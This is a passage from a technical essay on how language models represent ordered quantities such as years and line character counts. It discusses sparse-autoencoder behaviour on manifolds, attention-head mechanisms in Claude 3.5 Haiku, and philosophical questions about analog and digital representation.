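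These arguments concern the arrangement that minimises the loss, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic features, some of which occurred only together with others. A mathematical analysis of a two-feature case suggested that autoencoders would merge such features. None of them did, and none recovered the full set of true features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly with latents that mostly pointed far from the true directions. So even if seven latents are the best solution for seven clumps, a trained autoencoder may not learn them.

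### Splitting a range and splitting a kind

The base64 example differs from the circle in more than its clumps, because letters and digits are different kinds of character, and no character is halfway between them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a similar example, in which one latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. These subkinds existed before anyone trained an autoencoder, and distinguishing them can help a model predict text. By contrast, a latent that covers an arc of a uniform circle shares a boundary with its neighbour, and the points just on either side of that boundary are almost identical.

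In both cases the larger dictionary may have no latent for the general property, even if the model represents it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation* points out that the missing category, punctuation marks in general, may be the one that matters for the model's behaviour. The same is true of a determinable such as position in the week, so a list of narrow latents doesn't show that the model represents only narrow ranges.

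Some narrow latents instead represent combinations of features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. "Blue square" and "navy blue" are both narrower than "blue", but "blue square" combines values of two determinables, colour and shape, while "navy blue" is a more specific value of colour alone.

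To test whether an autoencoder has divided a continuous range or separated real subkinds, one could train several autoencoders of the same size and compare where one latent takes over from another. Boundaries between real subkinds should recur across autoencoders, while boundaries on an evenly covered range should vary. But boundaries can also recur because some values are more common, so one would need to steer the model's activations across the boundary as well, as Gupta and colleagues did between the weekdays. An abrupt change in the model's predictions would suggest that the model itself makes the distinction, while a gradual change would suggest that the autoencoder introduced it.

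A network can also divide a range itself. The 2023 update from Anthropic mentions a vision model with about ten neurons for curves, each responding to a different range of orientations. Chris Olah and Josh Batson tried to reproduce this in a small network trained on features arranged around a circle. They saw hints of what they called "emergent discretization", but warned that some of it might be a failure of training. The orientations where one such neuron takes over from the next could be as arbitrary as the cuts in the worked example. But later layers have adapted to those neurons' outputs, so moving the cuts would disrupt the network. The network never receives the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on it afterwards, so we can move their boundaries without changing what the network does.

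## Years in Llama 3.1: latents that each cover part of a range

The circles in the last section came from artificial data, so the researchers knew their shape in advance. In a language model, many manifolds contribute to each activation vector, and nobody knows their shapes. Bhalla and colleagues examined how sparse autoencoders divide several ranges in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperatures, ages and years. For temperature, one latent was active at the cold end and another at the hot end, roughly as one would expect. Some latents for years likewise carried information about the decade, but others were active for one year in every ten.

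### Capture, shattering and dilution

Like Modell and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation vector as a sum of points from different manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where $S$ is the small set of manifolds that the input involves. If every manifold is a straight ray, this becomes the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks fit the model exactly.

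Let $k$ be the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains a manifold. A circle has $k = 2$ and a helix has $k = 3$. An autoencoder *captures* the manifold if one fixed group $G$ of at most $k$ latents rebuilds every point on it to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\| m - \sum_{i \in G} f_i(m)\, w_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}.$$

The latents in $G$ then work like coordinates. The same few are available everywhere on the manifold, and their activations change smoothly from point to point.

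Bhalla and colleagues prove that an autoencoder captures a manifold if three conditions hold. The dictionary has to contain $k$ latents whose directions span the manifold's flat space, the reconstruction error has to be low, and no two latents in the dictionary may have directions that are too similar. If $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity between any two latents, ignoring its sign, the last condition is

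$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

The limit on cosine similarity between latents is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix. A dictionary that has begun to tile a manifold far exceeds it. With 24 latents on a circle, for example, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. The proof also assumes an ideal search for the latents that should be active, which a trained encoder does not perform. The theorem therefore guarantees capture under conditions that a real autoencoder need not meet.

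An autoencoder that fails to capture a manifold may still reconstruct it well by tiling it with latents that each cover a part. In *shattering*, the latents partition the manifold, and hardly any two are active at the same point. In *dilution*, the latents' regions overlap heavily and several are active at each point, but no group of $k$ or fewer latents accounts for the whole manifold.

### Known shapes and real activations

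The synthetic data from the last section consisted of six versions each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). Bhalla and colleagues rescaled the 48 manifolds to the same size, so that large ones would not dominate training, and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each test point was a sum of points from four manifolds. To measure capture, they kept only the few latents whose directions best explained a manifold and checked how well those latents' activations reconstructed it.

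The best limit was about four active latents, with shattering below it and dilution above. But four active latents cannot capture the manifolds in the full sense of the definition, because the eight shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average. A sum of four points therefore needs about ten active latents, and a limit of four allows only one per manifold. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents grouped most clearly by manifold at limits of about 8 to 16, which fits the estimate of ten better.

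They then trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with 500 million tokens. They used five designs, dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 latents, and, in most designs, limits of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. For the main tests, they kept only the autoencoders that explained at least 85 per cent of the variance. On average across manifolds and designs, the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions. They concluded that real autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

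This result depends on how many dimensions a manifold has. Bhalla and colleagues classify the years as a helix, with $k = 3$, but the activation for a year may also carry associations with wars, fashions or presidents. If so, a latent that reconstructs some of this extra variation is not redundant, and the model needs more than three latents partly because the activations for years vary in more than three dimensions.

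It is also unclear whether real autoencoders use too many latents at a time or too few. In the synthetic test, capture came between shattering and dilution, but Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same work, describes dilution as conceptually between shattering and capture. Whether a limit of 64 active latents is high depends on how many manifolds contribute to a typical activation, which nobody knows.

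### Decades and final digits

Bhalla and colleagues ran Llama on 199 prompts of the form "The date is" followed by a year, and recorded the activation at the last token. They then plotted how the top ten latents of each autoencoder varied with the year. In most autoencoders, some latents carried information about the decade, while others followed the final digit. One of these might be active for 1967, 1977 and 1987 but not for the years between.

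The pattern is probably not an artefact of one kind of autoencoder, because designs with different assumptions about how a network encodes concepts mostly gave similar results. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every design has such assumptions built in, and that they affect what it can detect.

"In the 1980s" is a determinable at an intermediate level, like "early in the week", and groups years that are close together. "Ending in 7" groups years that are ten years apart, so each is closer to many years outside the group than to any other year in it. The final digit is therefore better understood as a separate determinable with ten values. The latents represent a year as a combination of values on two dimensions, similar to how other latents represent a blue square, and only the decade latents cover part of a range.

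A single direction can pick out every tenth year if the activations contain waves that repeat at suitable intervals. Feucht and colleagues found waves in Llama's representation of sums with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Suppose that the representation of years contains them too, and let a latent combine the three with equal weight. At a distance of $\Delta$ years from its preferred year, its input is

$$s(\Delta) = \cos\frac{2\pi\Delta}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi\Delta}{5} + \cos\frac{2\pi\Delta}{2}.$$

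This is 3 when $\Delta$ is 0, 10 or 20, and never more than 0.5 for the years between. With a threshold of 1, the latent would be active only once every ten years. The wave with a period of 10 would not be enough alone to single out those years, because one year before or after its peak it is still at 81 per cent of its full height.

### A digital code or a way of writing

The latents for decades and final digits seem to split years by place value, representing 1987 as $10 \times 198 + 7$. Llama might therefore have a digital code for years, in Maley's sense, as well as the smooth curve that researchers have found for time.

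A simpler possible explanation is that a latent responding to every tenth year only detects which token the model has just read. *Number Cookbook* (2024) describes how Llama 3 splits numbers from left to right into tokens of up to three digits. *IGC* (2025), which analysed the tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, confirms that the fourth digit of a number always falls in the second token. The model thus receives 1987 as "198" and "7", a decade and a final digit. Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token, which for 1987 is just "7".

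Years also form a smooth curve in word embeddings, which usually treat each year as a single word. Karkada and colleagues derive the curve from the statistics of text, without referring to the digits. This is some evidence that the ten-year pattern comes from splitting the number.

But decimal structure in these models goes beyond the tokens. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes that place each digit of a number on its own circle, with 0 next to 9. On numbers up to 2,000 not seen in training, the probes got every digit right 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes that placed the whole number on a single circle were right less than 1 per cent of the time. Mistral has one token per digit, so its last token contains only the final digit,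 and the earlier digits must have come from other tokens in the number. The Llama probes also worked on number words from "zero" to "fifty", with up to 69 per cent accuracy.

Llama's errors support the same conclusion. When Levy and Geva asked it to add seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When they asked which of two numbers was larger, it was right 94 per cent of the time if the numbers differed only in the units, 97 per cent if only in the tens, and 92 per cent if only in the hundreds. The number sense, by contrast, follows Weber's law, so people should find 171 and 571 far easier to tell apart than 171 and 175.

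Models can represent a digit even when the text contains none. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports a feature shared by "2", "32", "172", "twelve" and "February". Feucht and colleagues fitted probes to the waves in ordinary addition, then used those probes to change Llama's answers to questions about months and weekdays. But they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that the waves alone may not control the answer.

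Levy and Geva tested the causal role of digits by moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact intended number in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases, but about half of its answers were close. They acknowledge that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

There is evidence that models represent years this way. *The Other Mind* (2025) compared several measures of the distance between years in ten models. Early layers mainly reflected numerical size on a logarithmic scale, while later layers developed a scale centred on a reference time. In Llama models, the two were about equally strong by the end of the network. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) fitted numbers with helices that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In three of five further tasks, the fit missed some of the structure the model used.

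So Llama probably has both a digital code for numbers and an approximate representation of when a year was, but it is doubtful that the final-digit latents are part of the approximate one. Modell's curve for time in Llama 2 came from the titles of songs, films and books, most of which contain no date. If the final digit were part of how a model represents time, some latent should respond to titles from 1967, 1977 and 1987 but not to titles from the years between. Finding such a latent would be surprising, and it is easy to test for one.

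The code may also be digital and analog at once, at different levels. Each digit's circle puts 7 next to 8, so the arrangement within one place preserves order, as the marks on an odometer wheel do. Combining the places makes the code digital. One could test for this by comparing the distances between the activations for neighbouring years. In a digital code, the step from 1989 to 1990 is longer than the step from 1988 to 1989, because both the decade and the final digit change, whereas on a helix the two steps are equally long. In Llama, the test would also have to include years written in words, since 1990 begins with a different token from 1989.

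### Finding the groups

We can use the year latents to study the year manifold only if we can identify them among the 32,768 latents. Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays by grouping latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this method can fail, because latents that capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular, and latents that cover distant parts of it need not be similar.

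They look instead at which latents are active together. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes how two latents depend on each other once we take all the others into account. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents that capture a manifold should have positive couplings, and latents that shatter it should have negative ones. Either kind of coupling suggests that latents belong together, so the method groups them by the absolute value of their couplings. It then checks whether the activations within each group vary in only a few dimensions.

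On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings clearly separated the three groups, but cosine similarity did not. However, this was a small test, and the couplings did about as well as a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. When applied to a whole autoencoder, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

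Bhalla and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable because many latents respond to several things, which obscures the pattern of co-activation. They call it a workaround until someone builds tools that search for manifolds directly. Fel, Kowal and Byun have since applied one such tool to vision models. It uses blocks of several dimensions instead of single directions.

The years also reveal a problem with how Bhalla and colleagues define dilution. They average the signs of the couplings in a group, and count a large group as diluted if the average is near zero. Imagine a perfectly tidy dictionary for 199 years, with one latent for each of about 20 decades and one for each of the 10 final digits. The decade latents exclude one another, as do the digit latents, which makes 235 negative couplings. Every decade latent is active together with digit latents, which makes 200 positive ones.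 The average sign is

$$\frac{200 - 235}{435} \approx -0.08,$$

so this dictionary counts as diluted. Yet it has no redundant latents, and Bhalla and colleagues describe dilution as lacking any coherent principle of organisation. The signs would be more informative if one did not average them. Negative couplings within two sets and positive ones between them would suggest that the group combines two determinables.

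### Unstable dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. With 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this can happen because there are many equally good ways to tile a manifold.

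To support this, Bhalla and colleagues compared autoencoders with different designs. The latents matched poorly, but the activations matched well when they compared only points on one manifold. This match is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, any two autoencoders that reconstruct a manifold accurately have to preserve its shape. The autoencoders would therefore agree there whatever made their latents differ.

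Some of the instability comes from training. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes it to two kinds of freedom in ordinary autoencoders. A latent's encoder can be scaled up and its decoder scaled down without changing the output, and the two can also point in different directions. Removing this freedom made dictionaries from different starting points more alike, although the data and any manifolds in them stayed the same. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that ordinary TopK dictionaries from different starting points grow steadily more similar as training continues, which would not happen if arbitrary cuts were the whole explanation.

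The unstable latents also don't look much like tiles on important manifolds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they mostly respond to rare details of how text is written. Tiling probably explains part of the instability, but nobody has measured how much.

### Canonical units

Even a perfectly stable method might not find the one correct list of latents. Leask and colleagues doubt that sparse autoencoders can find such a list, which they call a set of canonical units. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents, and it often broke a latent from a large dictionary into a combination of latents from a smaller one. For instance, a latent for 1987 might break into a latent for the 1980s and a latent for years ending in 7.

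This could happen without a manifold, since it only requires latents to combine features. But the years show how many lists can describe the same range. The following counts assume an ideal dictionary for 199 years on a helix.

| Latents for | Latents needed | Active for each year |
|---|---|---|
| Single years | 199 | 1 |
| Decades and final digits | about 30 | 2 |
| Coordinates of the helix | 4 | up to 3 |

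(The coordinates take four latents rather than three because activations cannot be negative.) Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. That is sensible for someone who wants a useful description, but it means a latent for 1987 is weak evidence that the model itself has a separate representation of 1987.

### Why steering one latent may do little

Researchers often find that changing a single latent has a weak or erratic effect on a model's output. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this happens because the manifold is curved while a single latent points along a straight line, so increasing the latent pushes the activation off the manifold. They showed that moving activations between neighbouring average points changes Llama's descriptions of temperature smoothly, but they did not compare this with steering single latents, so their explanation is plausible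 but untested.

Feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes, could have the same effect without any curvature. Suppose a model represents being a year by a direction $u$, and adds a perpendicular direction $v$ of the same length for 2001. An autoencoder could reconstruct $u + v$ with a general latent for years and a narrow one for 2001, whose activations would add up to 2. Or the narrow latent could point along $u + v$ and reconstruct it alone with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, while the general latent is inactive. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. *A is for Absorption* proves a similar result for any pair of features in which the narrower one never occurs without the broader one.

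Switching off the general latent would then make no difference to sentences about 2001. The two explanations imply different remedies. If curvature is the problem, changing several neighbouring latents together, so that the activation follows the curve, should restore the effect. If absorption is the problem, also changing the narrow latent that fires in its place should be enough, and the general latent alone should already work for most other years.

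Absorption also makes it harder to tell whether a model represents a determinable. In this example, the model has a common representation of years, since $u$ is present every time. The general latent for years doesn't activate on 2001, and this gap comes entirely from the autoencoder, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the model represents only specific years.

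## Counting characters in a line of text

With weekdays and years, it is hard to tell whether a model uses the order of the points or only the fact that they differ. The number of characters in a line of text is a clearer case. Source code, old emails, court rulings and many other texts have lines of limited width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The character count is probably the strongest candidate for an analog magnitude in a language model, because it has about 150 ordered values and later steps in the computation depend on the distances between them.

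In one of the prompts, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word needs ten characters. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. In a matching prompt, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both right, the model needs the number of characters in the line, the width of the lines, the difference between the two, and the length of a word it has not yet written. None of these numbers is in the input, since tokens are not labelled with their lengths.

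Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A curve in six dimensions

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. However, when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve rather than along one direction, as they would if the count were represented like the height of a thermometer's column. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variation in these averages, and the curve looks like a helix in the first three.

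A curve that bends through six dimensions can represent 150 character counts with vectors of similar length while keeping neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish. With a single direction, either the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, which causes trouble in a network that repeatedly rescales its activations, or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

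The bending has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two counts get farther apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Compressing many vectors that resemble only their neighbours into a few dimensions produces the same pattern. Position along the curve therefore preserves the order of the counts, but the straight-line distance between two vectors is not a reliable guide to how far apart their counts are.

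To test whether the model uses these six dimensions, the researchers first erased them at an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation for count $c$, the new activation was

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They made this change at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. Replacing only the part within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Since the word needs ten of the 50 characters, an ideal counter would stop breaking the line once the count fell to 40.

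Ten latents from a crosscoder cover the curve. A crosscoder is related to the sparse autoencoder but reads several layers together, and this one has a dictionary of 10 million latents. One latent is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two or three latents are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between their centres. Together, the ten reconstruct the curve closely, though with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

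### Building the count from token lengths

The model has to compute the count from the lengths of the tokens, which its first layer can read from their embeddings (the vectors that initially represent them). Most of this computation is done by attention heads, components that let a token use information from earlier tokens. A head can attend to several earlier tokens at once.

For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends only to the previous line break, and its output favours counts between 5 and 20. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Its output then favours a count of about 40, adjusted upwards if those tokens are long and downwards if they are short. Other heads behave similarly but switch at different points.

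The output of each such head lies roughly along a straight ray. No single component contains the whole range of counts, and only the sum of the heads' outputs forms a curve. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model represents the width of each line at the line-break token that ends it, on a separate curve from the one for the character count. To compute how much room is left, the model has to compare a point on one curve with a point on the other. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that make this comparison and called them boundary heads.

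A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's activation by another to get a key. The head attends more to an earlier token when the inner product of the query and that token's key is larger. In the activations themselves, the directions for counts and for widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found cosines close to 1 after a boundary head's matrices had acted on these directions. The best match for a count is then a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whether the lines are 50 or 120 characters wide.

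A plain circle shows how one pair of matrices can work for every width. Suppose that count $i$ lies at the angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ at the angle $\omega k$, and that the head rotates the counts forward by $\delta$ characters. The inner product is then

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \delta)\big),$$

which depends only on $k - i$, the number of characters remaining, and is largest when this equals $\delta$. On a straight line, the inner product would instead be proportional to $i \times k$. A count of 45 in a line of width 50 would give 2,250, and so would a count of 30 in a line of width 75, although 5 characters remain in the first case and 45 in the second.

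The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but a linear operation can still slide a curve along itself if the curve is made of several waves with different periods. Gurnee and colleagues found that such waves explain at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the same number of principal components, so the curve in Haiku is close to this form. Many other curves through six dimensions would separate the counts just as well, but no linear operation could slide those curves along themselves.

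One boundary head cannot distinguish all the possible numbers of remaining characters, because its outputs are similar when 5 and when 17 remain. A single orientation-sensitive neuron cannot distinguish left from right for much the same reason. Two other boundary heads have different offsets. The output of one changes most when between 5 and 15 characters remain, and the output of the other when between 10 and 20 remain. The sum of the three heads' outputs traces a curve with the values evenly spaced along it, and two principal components capture 92 per cent of its variation. Changing the activation within these two dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break.

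### Whether the next word fits

About 90 per cent of the way through the network, the activations represent both the number of characters left on the line, $r$, and the length of the next token, $l$, in nearly perpendicular directions. One flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the token fits ($l \le r$) from those where it does not ($l > r$), and later layers need only detect which side of it an activation is on.

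Gurnee and colleagues placed such a boundary using average activations and tested it on real text. It achieved an AUC of 0.91, which means that if we pick one token followed by a line break and one that isn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining error arises because Haiku sometimes guesses the next word wrong. The mechanism is also incomplete, since a word may consist of several tokens.

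The researchers used these findings to mislead the model. In listings of code changes, the characters "@@" mark a place where it can make sense to start counting, and some of the heads that normally look back to the previous line break also attend to this marker. In the "aluminum" prompt, the model had predicted a line break with a probability of 0.79. Inserting "@@" without changing the length of the line drew these heads' attention and disrupted that prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect mostly resembled code symbols. The test is useful because it changes only the text and does not edit the model's activations directly.

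### Other models and other counts

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), researchers at the company T-Tech looked for the same curve in models that anyone can download. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters predicted 63.8 per cent of line breaks correctly, while the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that the training text matters more than size. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe for the character count reached an $R^2$ of 0.79 at layer 5, and three principal components captured 97 per cent of the variation in the average activations.

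However, every line in these texts was wrapped at 150 characters. The characters used and the characters remaining therefore always added up to 150, and a probe for one would have worked equally well for the other. This makes it unclear which dimension the curve represents. In Llama, the curve turned almost exactly once per line, which would fit a representation of the fraction of the line used just as well. Gurnee and colleagues could separate these quantities because they varied the line width.

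*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) extends the question to other ordered quantities. Attention heads appear to build an arrangement for indentation and table rows over successive layers, as they do for characters. For the depth of nested brackets, they mostly use an arrangement already in the embeddings. The size of numbers had no clean manifold, although removing a small subspace still had a large effect.

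### Wider ranges for larger counts

The latents for larger counts are active over wider ranges, and so are probes trained to detect particular counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to how animals perceive number. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes neurons in humans, monkeys and birds that each respond most to a preferred number of dots, and neurons that prefer larger numbers respond more broadly. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* reports the same widening in maps of number across the human brain. A closer parallel may be the time cells in the hippocampus of rodents, which track the time since an event much as Haiku tracks the characters since a line break. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* reports that these cells represent time on a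 logarithmic scale, as the Weber–Fechner law predicts.

Weber's law requires the width of a latent's range to grow in proportion to the count, so a latent centred on 120 characters would have a range six times as wide as one centred on 20. Gurnee and colleagues say only that the widths grow slowly. The latents active from 35 to 55 and from 45 to 65 both have ranges 20 characters wide, whereas strict proportionality would make the second about 24 wide. But these figures are rounded, and the two latents are too close together to test the law.

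The error might also grow more slowly than Weber's law predicts, because the model estimates the count from the lengths of many tokens. If each token added an independent error, the total error would grow with the square root of the count. Four times as many characters would then double the error rather than quadruple it, as Weber's law predicts. Plotting the widths of all ten ranges against their centres on logarithmic scales could distinguish the two, since Weber's law predicts a slope of 1 and accumulated errors would give a slope of ½.

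The widening may also come partly from the data, since every line reaches a count of 10 but only long lines reach 140. A dictionary would tend to give common counts narrower latents, as with frequently mentioned years, and a probe trained on the same text would have a similar bias.

The clearest difference from the number sense is precision. Probes trained after layer 1 had a typical error of 5 characters. If the error were proportional to the count, and all counts up to 150 were equally common, it would be about 6 per cent of the count. People judging 150 dots, with the $w = 0.19$ used earlier, would typically be off by about 28. An error of 28 characters is about five words, and a model with such errors could not wrap long lines. Haiku's representation of the count also becomes more precise over the next few layers.

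Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested the law on quantities stated in text, such as numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, distances between activations matched differences between the quantities' logarithms better than differences between the quantities themselves at all 16 layers used for the main test. When the models compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama's Weber fraction was 0.20, which is within the human range, and Mistral's was 0.53.

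The figure for Llama makes it look more human than it is. Its accuracy was 75 per cent when the larger number was 5 per cent greater than the smaller, and only 89 per cent when it was three times as great. With $w = 0.19$, the formula for the number sense predicts 57 per cent and over 99.9 per cent respectively. So Llama did better than people would on close pairs and much worse on easy ones.

Cacioli also changed the activations along the direction that best predicted the logarithm of the number. At layer 5 of Llama, this affected comparisons about four times as much as a change in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random change. Later layers may use the arrangement in a way that this method would miss, but the result is a reason not to infer that a model uses an arrangement just because it is present. The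 evidence that a model uses the character count is better because researchers identified the attention heads that compare the count with something else.

### Ten latents or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. We can describe the model's state by which of the ten latents are active and how strongly, or by where the activation lies on the curve. Similarly, we can describe a boundary head by how strongly each count latent interacts with each width latent, or by how far the head slides one curve along the other. Apart from small reconstruction errors, each description determines the other.

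The two descriptions differ in length. If ten latents also covered the line width, a description based on latents would list up to 100 interactions for one boundary head and up to 300 for three. The geometric description needs one offset for each head. The researchers call the extra burden a "complexity tax", and they think that describing a model by its latents alone can be true but needlessly complicated.

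The longer description also obscures how general the mechanism is. In one prompt, the strongest interaction was between a latent for a count of 35 to 50 and a latent for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. This is correct, but we can't infer from it that the same head would pair a count of 115 with a width of 120. To see that, we would have to look at all the interactions together and notice that the strong ones lie along a diagonal.

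The geometric description also has a drawback, because researchers must know which quantity to measure before they can average the activations for each of its values. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. They found the right ones by using the latents. For concepts that are harder to put on a scale than a character count, the shorter, geometric description may be impractical to obtain.

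Dictionaries of three sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, so Gurnee and colleagues call the division canonical in some sense. On the evenly covered circle, by contrast, the cuts could be anywhere. The similarity also suggests that a larger dictionary does not keep tiling the curve more finely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the ranges, since a count has a lowest value and a circle does not. The dictionaries did split in another way, with three latents that all cover roughly 20 to 45 characters. One is active at every line width, one is more active on wide lines, and one is more active for counts near the end of the line.

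The model does not necessarily use a stable range as a single unit. The boundary heads act on the whole curve, and their operation does not change at 35 or 55. A count of 50 corresponds to a particular balance between two overlapping latents, and neither represents it alone.

### What the comparison requires of the curve

The boundary heads are the best evidence so far for the whole-dimension reading because each applies a single operation along an entire curve. Researchers did not find such an operation in Llama's calendar arithmetic.

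A boundary head works only because nearby counts have nearby points and equal steps have similar effects everywhere. It is therefore more than a lookup table that pairs each count with a suitable width, as a defender of the point-by-point reading could claim. With 150 perpendicular directions for the counts and as many for the widths, a head could store any pairing, and the order of the counts would be irrelevant. But the counts take up only six dimensions. If the widths also take up six, the comparison depends on at most 36 numbers, which is far too few to store 150 arbitrary pairings. So if we shuffled the counts along the curve, there would generally be no way to adjust the head's matrices to restore the mechanism.

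The representation is therefore analog on the account of Lee, Myers and Rabin, which requires a rule that uses relations among the vehicles. It fits Maley's definition less directly because, although distance along the curve increases with the count, the attention heads respond to how two points line up, not to an amount. As with a clock hand, "more represents more" applies more naturally to the arcs between points than to the points themselves.

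The gaps between the average points are also less of a problem than they were for weekdays. The early estimate is typically off by several characters, so ordinary activations probably fall all along the curve, and the model has to handle those between the averages too. An activation between the averages for 42 and 43 would represent a count of about 42 or 43, even though no line has 42.5 characters.

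None of this gives the model a state whose content is the number of characters in general. A boundary head compares two points at a time, much as the heating controller subtracts one column height from another, and the content "five characters remaining" belongs to the pair. But the model itself uses the arrangement of the points, whereas only the people who read a thermometer use the arrangement of its scale. In Haiku, a point represents about 42 characters partly because of how the model's own operations relate it to the other points, so the points don't have their contents independently. This supports the whole-dimension reading only if we count an arrangement that a system uses in this way as something the system represents.

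The two-part reading remains mostly untested. When the researchers subtracted the average for 42 and added the average for another count, any component shared by all the averages cancelled out, including any that marks the number as a character count. The comparison also doesn't need such a component to tell counts from widths, because counts come from the current token through the query and widths come from the line break through the key. Separate connections might distinguish number from duration in the brain in the same way.

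A better test would measure how far an activation extends into the six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues treat this length as a measure of the model's confidence in its estimate, though they did not study how the model handles uncertainty. If the length shrank in text without regular line breaks, where the count hardly matters, but stayed similar across counts in wrapped text, the presence of a count would vary separately from its value. One could then change only the length and see whether the model stops predicting line breaks or predicts them in the wrong places.

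## Colour: values within values and vague boundaries

It is harder to say which dimension a colour manifold represents, and which value a point on it represents, than it is for character counts. A line of text has an exact number of characters, and counts differ in only one respect, whereas colours can differ in several respects at once. Colours also come at different levels of specificity, since scarlet is a way of being red and red is a way of being coloured. And some shades are neither clearly red nor clearly orange.

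### Scarlet, red and colour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places red, blue and yellow at one level of colour, and scarlet, navy and buttercup at a more specific one. The levels can differ in their effects. In a standard example, a pigeon named Sophie pecks at anything red, while another, Alice, pecks only at scarlet, so a burgundy patch attracts Sophie but not Alice. Later components of a network might also differ in whether they respond to any red or only to a particular shade. Finding out which level a component uses would require testing it on many shades of red.

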